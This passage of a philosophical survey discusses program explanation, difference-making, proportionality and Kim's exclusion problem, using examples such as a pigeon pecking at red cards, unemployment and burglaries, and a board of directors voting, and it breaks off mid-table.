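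Although we choose which question to ask, the correct answer doesn't depend on us. If someone asks why there was only one A in Mary's class, the right answer is the curve, not the quality of the students' work, even for a person who dislikes structural explanations. This is also true of silly contrasts. Haslanger asks why Mary, rather than Barack Obama, got an A, and the correct answer is that Mary had registered for the class and taken the exam.

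The facts also limit which questions are worth asking. Garfinkel writes as if "Why did Mary get an A?" already presupposed the curve. Haslanger doubts this, at least in the modern technical sense of the word, and it seems that someone who had never heard of the curve could ask the question. Either way, the professor has ruled out a second A, a restriction Haslanger calls "a feature of the world, not just a feature of the conversational context". Anyone who asks what stopped Bob from getting an A as well as Mary has misunderstood how the class works, and we can correct them.

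The critic is right that the facts about unemployment do not determine whether we should ask about Smith and Jones or about the 100. People who argue over whether poverty is "really" structural may agree on every answer and differ over which question is important. Garfinkel knew this and thought that choosing a question often involves values, because asking any such question means taking something for granted. Someone who asks only why Smith rather than Jones is out of work assumes that one of them has to be. But we can check that assumption. If the town's firms would hire 50 more people after a training course, then it was wrong to treat the number of jobs as fixed, whichever question anyone preferred.

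## The rival view that higher-level causes are difference-makers

Jackson and Pettit defend structural explanations while accepting that whatever produces an effect lies at a lower level, and Garfinkel's argument works on any view of causation. Christian List and Peter Menzies offered a bolder defense in 2009. They argued in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle* that higher-level properties are causes in the full sense, and that the properties realizing them often aren't. They wrote about minds and brains, but their argument applies wherever one property supervenes on another.

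They borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo. Someone has trained a pigeon to peck only at red cards. The pigeon sees a scarlet card and pecks. Did it peck because the card was red, or because the card was scarlet? A card can't be scarlet without being red, and a scarlet card is enough to make the pigeon peck, so by Kim's exclusion principle the redness didn't cause the peck.

Yablo thought this was the wrong way round. "It pecked because the card was scarlet" suggests that the pigeon would have ignored a crimson card, which is false. On his view a cause should be *proportional* to its effect, with enough detail to account for the effect and no more. Redness is proportional to the pecking, but scarlet is too specific.

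### Two conditions for making a difference

List and Menzies turn this idea into a test. A property F makes a difference to G if and only if it meets two conditions:

- *Presence:* if F were present, G would be present (F □→ G).
- *Absence:* if F were absent, G would be absent (¬F □→ ¬G).

To apply each condition, we take the possible situations where its "if" clause is true and consider those most like the actual one. In the pigeon example, these have the same training and experimental setup, and nothing else interferes. On David Lewis's standard account of such conditionals, the presence condition would hold automatically whenever F and G are both actually present, because no other situation is as close to the actual one as it is to itself. List and Menzies instead treat situations that differ only in unimportant ways as equally close, so G must also be present in those situations whenever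 F is.

Their drug example shows the role of each condition. Patients can take 0, 50, 100, 150 or 200 milligrams, and any dose of at least 150 cures them. One patient takes 150 and recovers.

| Proposed cause | Presence condition | Absence condition |
|---|---|---|
| A dose above 50 mg | fails, because 100 mg doesn't cure | holds |
| A dose of exactly 150 mg | holds | fails, because 200 mg also cures |
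| A dose of at least 150 mg | holds | holds |

The presence condition excludes causes that are too vague, and the absence condition excludes causes that are too specific.

### How a cause can exclude its own realizer

Suppose a higher-level property M makes a difference to an effect B, and N is M's actual realizer. Does N also make a difference to B?

N meets the presence condition automatically. M and N are both actually present, so the closest situations with N are among the closest situations with M, and B occurs in all of those.

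Whether N is a difference-maker depends on the absence condition, which requires that B not occur in any of the closest situations without N. In some of these situations M may also be absent, and then B doesn't occur, because M makes a difference to it. In others M may still be present with a different realizer. If B occurs in even one of those, N fails the condition and is not a difference-maker.

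List and Menzies call the relation between M and B *realization-insensitive* when B would still occur if M had a different nearby realizer. They show that if M makes a difference to B in a realization-insensitive way, M's realizer makes no difference to B.

They state this as a revised exclusion principle: if one property supervenes on another, distinct property, the two do not both cause the same effect. "Cause" here means "make a difference to", whereas Kim's original principle was about a sufficient lower-level cause. Because the revised principle is symmetrical, a higher-level cause can also exclude its realizer. List and Menzies call this *downwards exclusion*, in contrast to the upwards exclusion philosophers usually have in mind, where the brain state excludes the intention as a cause.

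One of their examples comes from Richard Andersen's group at Caltech, which recorded neurons in a part of monkeys' brains that encodes plans to reach for a target. A computer program used the recordings to predict which of eight targets a monkey would reach for, and was right 67.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. The recordings were of average firing rates, and very different sequences of firings can give the same average. If a few neurons had fired in a different order, the monkey would have had the same intention and reached for the same target. So the intention, rather than the exact pattern of firings, made a difference to the reaching.

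However, an average firing rate is also a fact about the brain. It seems about as proportional to the reaching as the intention is, so a neuroscientist could accept the whole argument and still say that the cause was neural. Downwards exclusion rules out the most detailed lower-level property as a cause, but not every lower-level one. Individualists can make the same reply about society, as they did when they objected that "somebody who needs money" is still a description of an individual.

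Kim would reject the argument at the start, because he took a cause to be something that produces its effect. List and Menzies think nobody has made the idea of production clear. If production just means that the cause reliably suffices for the effect, a man who takes contraceptive pills thereby produces his own failure to get pregnant.

### When exclusion runs upwards, or not at all

Whether a realizer is excluded depends on the case. If the trainer had rewarded the pigeon only for pecking at scarlet cards, the pigeon would ignore a crimson card, so redness would fail the presence condition. Scarlet would then be the cause and would exclude redness, as Kim expected.

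Both properties can also be causes if M makes a difference to B, but B is absent from all the closest situations in which M has a different realizer. List and Menzies call such a relation *realization-sensitive* and see it as a special case.

It may be less special than they suggest, because the condition also holds when there are no such situations. Suppose the laboratory owns only scarlet and cyan cards. If the card hadn't been scarlet, it would have been cyan, and the pigeon wouldn't have pecked. So scarlet makes a difference as well as redness, even though the pigeon would still have pecked at a crimson card if the laboratory had owned one.

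The same thing can happen in the town whose cannery closed, if a slump was bound to close either the cannery or the brewery. Then in some of the closest situations where the cannery workers kept their jobs, the brewery workers lost theirs and burglaries rose anyway. So the rise in unemployment counts as a cause of the burglaries, but the cannery layoffs don't. If instead the cannery closed only because its owner had been stealing from it, nobody would have lost a job without those layoffs, so the layoffs and the rise in unemployment both count as causes.

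The brewery workers would have responded to unemployment in the same way in both versions, so Jackson and Pettit's comparative information is the same. Downwards exclusion also requires that a replacement for the actual realizer was readily available. Whether it holds depends too on how precisely we describe the realizer. A list of the 800 names fails the absence condition even in the version with the dishonest owner, because burglaries would still have risen if the cannery had kept one person on.

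List and Menzies admit that they first assumed, without argument, that the closest alternative to scarlet was another shade of red. They defend this assumption by saying that people generally want causal claims to hold under small changes in the circumstances. Lewis imagined writing a strong letter of recommendation that gets one candidate a job, so a rival takes a job in a distant city, meets someone there, and has descendants who would otherwise never have been born. A descendant's death depends on the letter, but hardly anyone would say that the letter caused it, because so many small changes would have broken the connection. List and Menzies suggest that researchers in the special sciences, such as psychology, similarly look for causal relations that hold however the higher-level property is realized.

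This is plausible as a description of what scientists look for, but it doesn't show that realizers aren't causes. Ordinary judgment doesn't seem to support that conclusion either. Blanchard and colleagues contrast List and Menzies with "conciliationists", who let a property and its realizer both be causes, and the laypeople in their experiments were also willing to count both as causes. Shapiro, in *Mental Manipulations and the Problem of Causal Exclusion*, agrees with List and Menzies that Kim relied on a biased conception of causation, but thinks they rely too heavily on the distinction between realization-sensitive and realization-insensitive properties.

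### Political patterns that survive a change of people

In 2013 List and the political theorist Kai Spiekermann applied the idea to political science. They accept that political events result from what individuals think and do. But they argue that a non-reductive explanation is needed when a social regularity is robust to changes among the individuals. An individualistic explanation may be enough, in their view, when the regularity would break down if the individuals were arranged differently. They take their examples from research on ethnic conflict, social networks and international relations.

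Duverger's law may be a regularity of the robust kind. Countries that elect each legislator by simple plurality in a single district tend to end up with two large parties. Voters may abandon small parties because they don't want to waste their votes, or donors and ambitious politicians may abandon them first. If either would be enough, then an account of why voters deserted a third party in one election doesn't explain why the pattern returns with other people and other motives. Jackson and Pettit's example of unemployment lacked this kind of variety. (India has many parties under the same electoral rule, so the law is robust only up to a point.)

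List and Spiekermann's proposal makes the dispute about individualism partly empirical, which seems an advantage. It also leaves less room than Jackson and Pettit's view for individual and structural explanations to both be good. If only difference-makers explain, then whenever exclusion applies, at most one of the two explanations is good, namely the one that fits the effect better.

The better fit also depends on which effect we are explaining. Suppose one of the town's 80 burglars breaks the window of a hardware shop. If that burglar had stayed at home, the window would not have broken, so the decision to go out made a difference to whether the window broke, but not to whether burglaries rose that year.

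### Pettit's comparison

Pettit (2017), in *The Program Model, Difference-makers, and the Exclusion Problem*, compares the two accounts. He defines programming slightly more strictly than he did earlier, requiring that every possible realizer of a property, not just most, would bring about the effect. A property is a difference-maker if it programs for the effect and its absence programs for the absence of the effect. Difference-makers are therefore a subclass of programming properties.

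For example, the card's being scarlet programs for the pecking, because the pigeon pecks at scarlet cards of every size and material. But it isn't a difference-maker, because the pigeon might also peck at a card that isn't scarlet. Or suppose a gang in the nearest city was ready to move into the cannery town if its residents stayed honest. Burglaries would then have risen even without the layoffs, so unemployment programmed for the rise but made no difference to whether it happened. List and Menzies deliberately leave backup causes like this gang out of their account. But backups are common in social life, and Jackson and Pettit's replacement burglars and Garfinkel's foxes are both examples.

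Pettit's classification of difference-makers as a subclass of programmers holds only if we ignore distant realizers or leave out realization-sensitive causes. Suppose the pigeon that pecks only at scarlet is in the laboratory with only scarlet and cyan cards. Redness then meets both of List and Menzies's conditions, since a red card would be scarlet and a card that wasn't red would be cyan. But redness doesn't program for the pecking, because crimson is also a possible realizer of redness, and the pigeon wouldn't have pecked at a crimson card.

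The difference-making view also seems to treat two very different facts alike. Suppose a woman picks up a glass because she intends to drink. The exact state of her brain isn't a difference-maker, because a slightly different state would have realized the same intention. The fact that she had some intention or other isn't one either, because she might have intended to leave the room instead. If only difference-makers are causes, both facts are equally irrelevant to her picking up the glass. This is hard to accept, because her brain state was enough to move her arm towards the glass, while merely having some intention could have led her to do almost anything.

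List and Menzies could reply that they deny only that the brain state is a difference-maker. The brain state was still sufficient for the movement, and it realized the intention that did make the difference, so it can be relevant in another way. But this reply brings the two views closer together, because anyone who gives it accepts that a property can matter causally without making a difference, which the program model already allows.

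Pettit thinks the program model is a simpler answer to Kim, and in one respect it clearly is, because it doesn't require the absence condition. But on that model only lower-level causes produce effects, which List and Menzies never concede.

### Scarlet rather than cyan

*High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'* (Franklin-Hall 2016) raises a more general worry about whether proportionality picks out a level at all. It is directed at James Woodward, who understands causes in terms of interventions. Roughly, one variable causes another if someone could change the second by changing the first and nothing else. Woodward thinks that, other things being equal, a good explanation cites a variable whose alternative values go with alternative values of the effect, so he prefers "the card was red" to "the card was scarlet".

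But a variable needs only two values, and we can choose both. If we choose scarlet and cyan as the card's colors, changing it from scarlet to cyan would change pecking to not pecking, and each value of the cause goes with exactly one value of the effect. "Scarlet rather than cyan" is therefore just as proportional as "red rather than not red". Franklin-Hall shows that we can construct a very detailed variable like this for any event, so proportionality can't favor the higher level.

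We could instead require the values to cover every way in which the effect might come about. That rules out "scarlet rather than cyan", which covers only two colors, but it also rules out "red rather than not red". Suppose the pigeon also pecks when someone feeds it, tickles its chin or electrically stimulates its cerebellum. Under this requirement, the best explanation is that the pigeon saw a red card or got food or a tickle or an electric shock, which tells us almost nothing about why it pecked.

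The result is no better in Garfinkel's rabbit example. Ecologists might explain a shortage of rabbits by a boom in foxes. Under the stricter requirement, they should explain it by either a boom in foxes, or a flood, or human hunters, or rabbit influenza, or an earthquake that collapsed the warrens, or anything else that could have reduced the population.

Franklin-Hall also considers preferring *stable* causal relations, which depend on fewer background conditions. The long list looks unstable because, for example, the red card works only in good light and food may work only if air carries the smell. But we can write these conditions into the list, as in "a red card in good light, or food in moving air, or ...", which makes it perfectly stable but leaves it just as empty. Franklin-Hall concludes that we need to limit which variables may appear in explanations. The limit might be metaphysical,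 such as Lewis's requirement that properties be natural, or practical, such as the philosopher John Campbell's preference for variables that people can control.

The first half of this criticism applies less to List and Menzies, since they compare a property's presence only with its absence. But if the laboratory's only cards are scarlet and cyan, "not scarlet" amounts to "cyan". The second half applies to them too. The property of *seeing a red card or being tickled* meets both of their conditions, because the pigeon pecks when it is present and doesn't when it is absent. It also passes Pettit's test, as does "somebody coughed or part of the ceiling fell down".

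Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, replies that Franklin-Hall has misunderstood what proportionality requires. On Blanchard's view, the point of an explanation is to identify changes that would have prevented the effect. "Red rather than not red" does this well because it identifies the card's color as the thing to change and shows which colors would have worked. "Scarlet rather than cyan" leaves out most of those colors. The long list covers more possibilities, but a reader can't tell from it whether to change the card or stop the tickling, even though the pigeon wasn't being tickled.

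This matches how people use explanations. A town council can act on "burglaries rose because unemployment did", but can do very little with "burglaries rose because unemployment did, or the police went on strike, or the streetlights failed". Still, Blanchard's reply works only if we can already tell that color is one factor and that color-or-tickling is not. That is easy in the pigeon example but harder with social properties such as "capitalism" or even "unemployment", which may group together several different things.

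### Measuring proportionality

According to Blanchard, Woodward has since dropped the requirement that each value of the cause go with a different value of the effect, because of an example from Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober. In the example, Y equals 6 both when X is 3 and when X is 22, yet "Y was 6 because X was 3" seems no worse an explanation than "Y was 6 because X was 3 or 22". On the revised view, an explanation that lists every shade of card, with the pigeon's response to each, is as good as one that divides the cards into red and not red. Blanchard isn't entirely convinced, but if Woodward is right, proportionality supports the ecumenical claim that both levels can explain, rather than the claim that the higher level takes precedence.

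Gebharter and Eronen (2023), in *Quantifying Proportionality and the Limits of Higher-Level Causation and Explanation*, reach a similar result with information theory. They start from *I*, the amount that someone's uncertainty about the effect falls when they learn how an intervention has set the cause. To measure proportionality, they divide *I* by the joint uncertainty about cause and effect:

proportionality = I(effect; cause) / H(effect, cause)

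Dividing *I* by the uncertainty about the effect alone gives a measure of *specificity*, which is how completely the cause settles the effect.

The pigeon shows how these can differ. Suppose the cards are scarlet, crimson, cyan and navy in equal numbers, and the pigeon pecks at the two reds. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

| Description of the card | Information about pecking (*I*) | Joint uncertainty | Proportionality | Specificity |
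|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact shade | 1 bit | 2 bits | 0.5 | 1 |
| Red or not red | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 | 1 |

"Red or not red" is twice as proportional as the exact shade, but it gives no more control over the pigeon. Anyone who can choose the exact shade can decide whether the pigeon pecks. If the pigeon pecked only at scarlet, the exact shade would still have a specificity of 1, while the specificity of "red or not red" would fall to about 0.38.

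Gebharter and Eronen conclude that proportionality is irrelevant to whether higher-level causes are autonomous, and that specificity is much more informative. Since the lower-level facts fix the higher-level ones, a higher-level variable can at best carry the same information about an effect as a complete lower-level variable, but in a shorter form.

This partly supports individualists, but less than Elster and Taylor wanted. A council that knew exactly who was out of work, and what would happen under every possible set of job losses, would know at least as much about burglaries as it could learn from the unemployment rate. But most of that information would concern people who kept their jobs, and a detailed history of the actual burglaries would leave it out.

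## Is programming a causal role or only information about causes?

Jackson and Pettit say that a programming property is causally relevant to an effect it does not produce. Critics suspect that "causally relevant" is only a polite term for a lesser status. Unemployment may be called causally relevant, but particular job losses and the people who suffered them still produce every effect attributed to it.

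Some of Jackson and Pettit's own wording suggests that programming is not a causal role. As Beebee points out, their 1990 paper at one point describes a property that programs for an effect as "perfectly inert", and Jackson wrote in 2012 that "functional properties do not do any causing". Beebee thinks their account is closer than Pettit now admits to *epiphenomenalism*, the view that a property accompanies the causes of an effect but has no causal role itself. She doesn't mean this as a criticism, since she thinks explanations that cite such properties can still be informative and useful.

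### The charge of demotion

Kim granted the properties in program explanations only "informational relevance", and he meant this as a criticism. Demeter traces it to Kim's principle of *explanatory realism*, that one event causally explains another only if the two really stand in an appropriate causal relation. Kim thought any weaker standard would "merely cheapen the idea of causal explanation".

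On Kim's theory of events, which *Beyond Program Explanation* sets out, an event is an object's having a certain property at a certain time. An explanation that cites a different property therefore cites a different event, and satisfies the principle only if that property is efficacious. "Somebody coughed" doesn't satisfy it merely because the cough was Bob's and Bob's cough annoyed the conductor. Jackson and Pettit reject the assumption that an explanation must cite an efficacious property, so the principle restates the disagreement without settling it.

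An easy reply to Kim is to adopt Lewis's weaker standard, on which explaining an event causally just means giving information about its causal history. Program explanations meet that standard. Demeter finds this reply unsatisfactory because the standard is too weak. Explanations by Kim's supervenient causes would also meet it, including "somebody coughed" when the conductor minds only Bob's coughs.

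Two other critics doubt that the model makes any progress with the metaphysics. One of them, Mariam Thalos, argued in 1998 that the social sciences need to show that they have a legitimate place alongside physics, and that Jackson and Pettit's account of structural explanation doesn't treat this problem in any importantly new way. If we believe that physical or individual causes produce everything, we may wonder what is left for social structures to do. Someone might agree with Thalos because the model keeps that belief and only adds a name for how structures are related to those causes.

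Sven Walter argued in 2005 that no way of spelling out program explanation protects irreducible mental properties from Kim's exclusion argument. The version Walter finds most promising is that the effect would still have occurred if something else had realized the property. Walter argues that this condition is neither necessary nor sufficient for causal relevance.

Walter is probably right that programming isn't necessary for a property to be relevant. In Michael Scriven's example, paresis is a brain disease that develops in a minority of people with untreated syphilis. "He has paresis because he had syphilis" seems a good causal explanation, though most cases of syphilis would not have led to paresis. But Jackson and Pettit can accept this, because they present programming as only one way for a property to be relevant. Walter's claim that programming isn't sufficient is a greater threat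 to their view, which requires it to be sufficient.

### The metal ladder

Even someone who agrees with Kim about efficacy has to distinguish the higher-level properties that help explain an effect from those that are irrelevant to it. Pettit gives an example in which properties of both kinds have the same realizer.

Suppose a painter's metal ladder touches a power line and the current kills him. The same free electrons in the metal realize the ladder's electrical conductivity, thermal conductivity and opacity, but only the electrical conductivity programs for the electrocution. We can see this by imagining ladders in which something other than free electrons realizes each property.

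| Property | Another ladder that has it | Would the painter have died? |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical conductivity | wood soaked in salt water, where ions carry the current | yes |
| Thermal conductivity | diamond, where vibrations of the atoms carry the heat | no |
| Opacity | dry wood | no |

The ladder example is a strong reply to Kim's claim that program explanation hardly differs from supervenient causation. An account of what mattered in the accident has to distinguish the ladder's electrical conductivity from its opacity, but Kim's definition of a supervenient cause does not. The electron cloud that led to the painter's death fixes both properties, so both meet the definition equally well.

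Kim could answer with his view that a higher-level property inherits its causal powers from its realizer on each occasion, and may inherit only some of them. Perhaps opacity inherits the electron cloud's power to cast a shadow, and electrical conductivity inherits the cloud's power to carry a current. But the natural way to decide which powers belong to which property is to ask what other opaque things and other conductors can do. That means comparing different realizers, as Jackson and Pettit do.

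The conductivity still doesn't produce the death. Pettit conceded in his 2017 comparison with List and Menzies that a small part of Kim's challenge remains. Electrical conductivity is relevant to the death only because the electrons carried a current, while the electrons' efficacy doesn't depend in the same way on anything at a higher level.

Still, "informational" seems a misleading word for the way the ladder's conductivity, unlike its opacity, is relevant to the painter's death. Information usually depends on what somebody already knows, but whether a diamond ladder would have killed the painter doesn't depend on anyone's knowledge. It was a fact about ladders and power lines before anyone explained the accident.

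### One occurrence or two?

In *Beyond Program Explanation*, Cynthia and Graham Macdonald think Pettit didn't need to give higher-level properties a lesser role. Their objection is a dilemma about how one property can ensure another, as with a woman's intention to drink and the brain state that moves her arm.

If the occurrence of the intention and the occurrence that moved her arm are separate, "ensures" seems to mean "causes", which Pettit denies. If they are the same occurrence, it is clear how one ensures the other, but then the occurrence of the intention moved her arm, and the intention is efficacious after all.

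The Macdonalds accept the second option. On their view, a single event can be an instance of both a mental property and a physical one, so the two do not compete. Pettit had already objected that this makes a belief relevant only as a neural state, not as a belief. The Macdonalds agree that identity alone secures only efficacy and that relevance requires something more.

By the same reasoning, the ladder's being opaque and its being a conductor might be a single occurrence, the one that killed the painter. Both properties would then be efficacious, but we would still have to explain why the conductivity mattered and the opacity didn't. The Macdonalds may well be right that Pettit should have treated the instances as identical. That would give him efficacious instances, but he would still need programming to pick out the right property.

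Identity also fails to cover cases like the flask, where the actual cause is only part of the realizer. An instance of boiling can't be identical with the impact of a few molecules, so identity doesn't make the boiling efficacious. The Macdonalds set the flask aside, but it is a bigger problem for them than for Pettit. His conditions require only that the higher-level property bring with it, in some non-causal way, a lower-level property that produces the effect. Part of the realizer can meet this requirement, because a whole doesn't cause its parts.

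Social properties often resemble the flask. The rise in unemployment consisted of 800 job losses, and perhaps only 80 of them led to burglaries.

The Macdonalds also ask why so many different realizers should have the same effect. It would be an enormous coincidence if every brain state that could realize the intention to drink just happened to move the arm towards the glass. Pettit answers that evolution, and perhaps culture, designed us that way. The Macdonalds reply that natural selection favors properties because of their effects, so Pettit's answer assumes that intentions have effects.

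Pettit could say that selection needs only a reliable connection between having an intention and acting on it, and that programming is such a connection. But it's still worth asking why different social realizers would have the same result, because usually nobody designed them. For unemployment the answer is fairly simple. Most people need money and few have much saved, so different sets of job losses have similar results. Where we can't find such an answer, we should probably be less confident that different realizers would have had the same result.

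Finally, the Macdonalds object that many theories of causation would count a programming property as a full cause anyway. On a counterfactual theory, for example, a property is a cause if the effect would not have happened without it, and they say the program model requires programming properties to meet this condition. But the example of the gang waiting to move into the cannery town showed that it doesn't. Many programming properties are causes on a counterfactual theory, but programming isn't what makes them causes.

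### Higher levels and higher orders

In *Program explanation and higher-order properties*, Bliss and Fernandez argue that the program model covers fewer explanations than Jackson and Pettit thought. They distinguish higher-level properties from higher-order ones. They think the model can show that explanations by higher-level properties are autonomous, but cannot show this for most explanations by higher-order properties.

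Philosophers use "higher-level" and "higher-order" in several ways. In one common usage, Kim's, levels distinguish wholes from their parts. A town's unemployment rate is at a higher level than its residents' having or lacking jobs. A higher-order property is the property of having some property that plays a certain role, and it belongs to the *same* thing as the property that realizes it. A coin, for instance, counts as money because it has some feature that leads people to accept it in payment, and being money and having that feature are both properties of the coin.

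The definition of a higher-order property may already include the effect that the property is meant to explain. This worry applies to fragility, and Beebee extends it to all functional properties.

In a 2017 passage that Beebee discusses, Pettit replies that functional states differ from dispositions because several conditions define them, not just one. Even if grimacing is one of the typical effects that define pain, explaining a grimace by someone's pain connects it with the other defining conditions, such as pain's typical causes.

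Beebee isn't persuaded. When the organizers of a seminar invited a speaker, their invitation had the property of being a potential cause of the seminar. That property didn't guarantee the seminar, since the speaker's train might have been cancelled. Yet the seminar surely didn't take place because the invitation was a potential cause of it. So a property can be distinct enough from an effect to leave room for chance and still not be causally relevant.

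Pettit's reply seems better than this allows. "Potential cause of the seminar" has only one condition in its definition and directs us to nothing else, whereas pain directs us to a good deal. As Beebee herself says, someone who grimaces and says "ouch" might be looking for sympathy, acting in a play, or obeying a person who has threatened to kidnap their cat. Explaining the grimace by pain excludes all of these.

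So the objection only slightly weakens explanations that cite unemployment or the number of foxes, which are properties of wholes. It matters more for properties that people define by a role. For each of those, we need to check how much of the effect the definition already includes.

### Effects that would have happened anyway

Suppose a man takes contraceptive pills every day and doesn't get pregnant. The result would have been the same with any brand, so it is insensitive to how the property of taking a contraceptive is realized. But he didn't avoid pregnancy *because* he took the pills. This seems to clearly illustrate Walter's claim that such insensitivity isn't sufficient for causal relevance. A social example is a landlocked country that passes a law against piracy and would have no pirates however the law was worded.

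Pettit can answer that his account requires the lower-level property to actually produce the effect. The hormones in the man's pills did not produce his failure to get pregnant, so taking the pills did not program for it.

This is the right result, but it depends on an idea of production that the program model doesn't explain, and it is especially hard to say how a failure to get pregnant is produced. List and Menzies instead exclude the pills because the man wouldn't have got pregnant without them either. Pettit can't simply borrow this test, since it would also exclude unemployment in the town with the gang. The layoffs there did lead people to steal, in ways we can trace, whereas the pills played no part in the man's not getting pregnant. The program model has to rely on lower-level details to distinguish a cause with a backup from a property that did nothing.

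A related objection uses the early video game Pong, in which players hit a ball back and forth with paddles on a screen. *Playing Pong with the Mind?* argues that the program model finds causation even where the relation between events is intuitively epiphenomenal. For example, the ball on the screen appears to bounce off the paddle, but the electronics are only drawing one picture after another.

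How serious this is depends on what "the ball met the paddle" refers to. If it refers to a pattern of light on the glass, it fails Pettit's first condition, because the electronics caused the pattern and the pattern doesn't non-causally ensure that they are in the right state. If it refers to the state of the game, which the electronics realize, then that state does program for the ball's turning back. But then it no longer seems wrong to say that the ball turned back because it met the paddle, since the ball would have gone past if the player had moved the paddle away.

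### What could an all-knowing being still learn?

Program explanations also came up in a debate about moral realism, the view that some things really are right or wrong. Gilbert Harman had argued that moral properties don't help explain anything we observe. If we see children set fire to a cat and judge that this is wrong, our upbringing explains the judgment, whether or not the act really was wrong. Alexander Miller considered whether wrongness could program for what we observe, and concluded that this wouldn't help moral realists, because someone with unlimited knowledge could do without program explanations, even if people with limited knowledge may need them.

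If Miller is right, the point applies equally to societies. *Moral realism and program explanation* (2007) uses the flask of boiling water to argue that he is wrong. In this example, molecules x, y and z cracked the flask. God knows this, and also knows that molecules u, v and w were next to hit the same spot. So God can explain why u, v and w would have cracked the glass if x, y and z had missed.

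It follows logically that the glass would have cracked *somehow* if x, y and z had missed. *Moral realism and program explanation* says that God doesn't thereby have an explanation of this more general fact, because someone who can explain one claim can't always explain everything that follows from it. For example, any claim about molecules logically entails that 2 + 2 = 4, but no fact about molecules explains why 2 + 2 = 4. The general fact needs a general explanation, which is that if the water is boiling, *some* molecules are moving fast enough to break the glass.

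The comparison with arithmetic is not very convincing. Every statement entails that 2 + 2 = 4, whatever it is about, but the claim about u, v and w is highly relevant to whether the glass would have cracked. If we know which molecules were next and why they would have broken the glass, we seem to have at least one good explanation of why it would have cracked anyway.

But this explanation covers only the case in which x, y and z miss and everything else stays the same. To know that the glass was practically certain to crack, God would have to consider u, v and w missing too, and every other way the molecules could have moved. It would be just as hopeless for us to do the same for a town. If 800 of its 8,000 workers lose their jobs, the number of possible groups of 800 has more than 1,100 digits.

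A being who knew every lower-level fact and law could work through all of these sets and find that burglaries rise for almost every one. Miller is right that a program explanation would not tell it any fact that it couldn't deduce. But if we asked the being *why* burglaries rise across nearly all of these cases, it could recite them, or it could tell us that in each one a great many people had lost their jobs. The second answer is the program explanation. The being could work it out without our help, but that doesn't show that the explanation is dispensable.

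*Moral realism and program explanation* adds that if program explanations are indispensable for boiling water, they should be even more indispensable for morality, where the connection between levels is looser. By the same argument, they should also be more indispensable for loosely defined social properties, such as being a church, than for unemployment. However, a looser connection also makes it harder to show that the property ensures anything. We know why boiling water contains fast molecules, but it is much less clear what being a church ensures.

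Harman may have wanted to know how moral properties fit into the natural world at all, and an explanation can be indispensable without answering that question. This limit applies to both the debate and Thalos's complaint. There is less to explain about how unemployment fits in, since everyone agrees that it consists of people without jobs.

### Four tests of standing

Whether programming counts as a causal role depends on what a causal role is supposed to provide. Someone might want at least four things from it, and programming does better on some than on others.

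| Test | Does a programming property pass? |
|---|---|
| *New information:* does citing it add anything to a full history of what actually happened? | Yes, unless its definition already includes the effect. To a being who also knew every law and could work out every alternative, it adds no new fact. |
| *Selection:* does it stand out from other properties with the same realizer? | Yes. |
| *Guidance for intervention:* does knowing about it help someone to change the outcome? | Partly. |
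| *Production:* does the effect occur in virtue of it? | No. |

The test of guidance matters most in practice. Beebee describes Sally, who is getting ready slowly because she thinks her train leaves in half an hour, when it leaves in twenty minutes. Nobody can adjust her neurons, but a friend can point at the clock. Similarly, a central bank can't decide which people find work, but it can cut interest rates and expect unemployment to fall.

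Beebee contrasts this with a property that would be useless. If exactly two chemicals made a plant flower and we could easily add either, it wouldn't help us to think about the property of containing some chemical or other that makes plants flower, because we could just add one of the two. Higher-level properties are most useful when we can't act on the realizers individually, and we seldom can in a society.

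Programming only partly passes this test, because it is a better guide to bringing something about than to preventing it. If the level of unemployment programs for burglaries, a large rise in unemployment will very probably lead to more of them. But finding everyone a job won't necessarily keep burglaries down, since the gang from the next city may commit them instead. To prevent burglaries, the council needs to find a difference-maker. The ladder's conductivity probably both programmed for the accident and made a difference to whether it happened, which is why electricians buy fiberglass ladders.

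Useful guidance more or less shows that the property is causal on Woodward's theory, which ties causes to interventions. Beebee thinks it doesn't show this. A witness to a hit-and-run asks for something to write with, gets a pencil, and takes down the car's number. It makes sense to ask for a writing implement when any kind will do, but we needn't suppose that the pencil's being a writing implement caused anything beyond what its being a pencil caused.

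A programming property, by definition, does not produce its effect. Anyone who reserves the word "cause" for what produces an effect, as Kim did, will say that on Jackson and Pettit's account unemployment does not cause crime, and in that sense of the word it doesn't. But this gives individualists little support, because a burglar's need for money doesn't, strictly speaking, produce the burglary either.

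## What programming says about the attitudes of organized groups

People ascribe beliefs and intentions to boards, courts and governments, but not to social facts such as an unemployment rate. In *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit apply the program model to these attitudes. They accept that whatever a group does, some individual does in its name. List's *Do group agents have free will?* (2023) summarizes their strategy as holding that both the group and its members control what happens, the group by programming for it and the members by carrying out the program.

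When the company's board decides to close its factory, the plant manager locks the gates. If she were ill that day, her deputy would lock them, and if both resigned in protest, head office would send someone else. In *Collective Responsibility and Group-Control*, Szigeti describes how this kind of division of labor is supposed to work, with another person stepping in when someone fails to perform a role. So the board's intention programs for the locking of the gates, and the plant manager, who remains free to refuse, happens to be the person who carries the program out.

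The example fits Pettit's conditions less neatly than it seems to. A programming property has to bring the efficacious property with it in some non-causal way, as boiling brings fast-moving molecules. But the board's vote in March led to the closure in December through an ordinary chain of causes, in which the chair sent the plant manager a letter and she locked the gates because of it. The non-causal connection is between the board's judgment and the pattern of the directors' votes, together with the company's arrangements for turning votes into decisions. Individuals therefore contribute to a group's act both by casting the votes that make up its judgment and by acting on that judgment, and these need not be the same people.

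### Three directors

Suppose the board has only three directors, Ann, Raj and Leo, and has agreed to close the factory if and only if two things are true:

- *p:* the factory can no longer compete;
- *q:* the company can afford to close it.

The directors vote on p and q separately. If a majority accepts each, the board accepts "p and q", and the plant manager then closes the factory.

| | p | q | p and q |
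|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | yes | yes | yes |
| Raj | yes | no | no |
| Leo | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The factory closes, although two of the three directors think it shouldn't.

Each director has four possible positions, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 profiles of opinion. A majority for p can be all three directors or any of the three pairs, and the same goes for q. The board therefore accepts both in 4 × 4 = 16 profiles. In ten of these, at least two directors accept the conclusion themselves. In the other six, one pair supports p and a different pair supports q, so only the director who belongs to both pairs accepts the conclusion.

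Which properties program for the closure, and which make a difference to it? Assume for now that the directors vote sincerely, the company follows the procedure, and some manager always acts on the board's decision.

| Property | Factory closes when it is present | Factory closes when it is absent |
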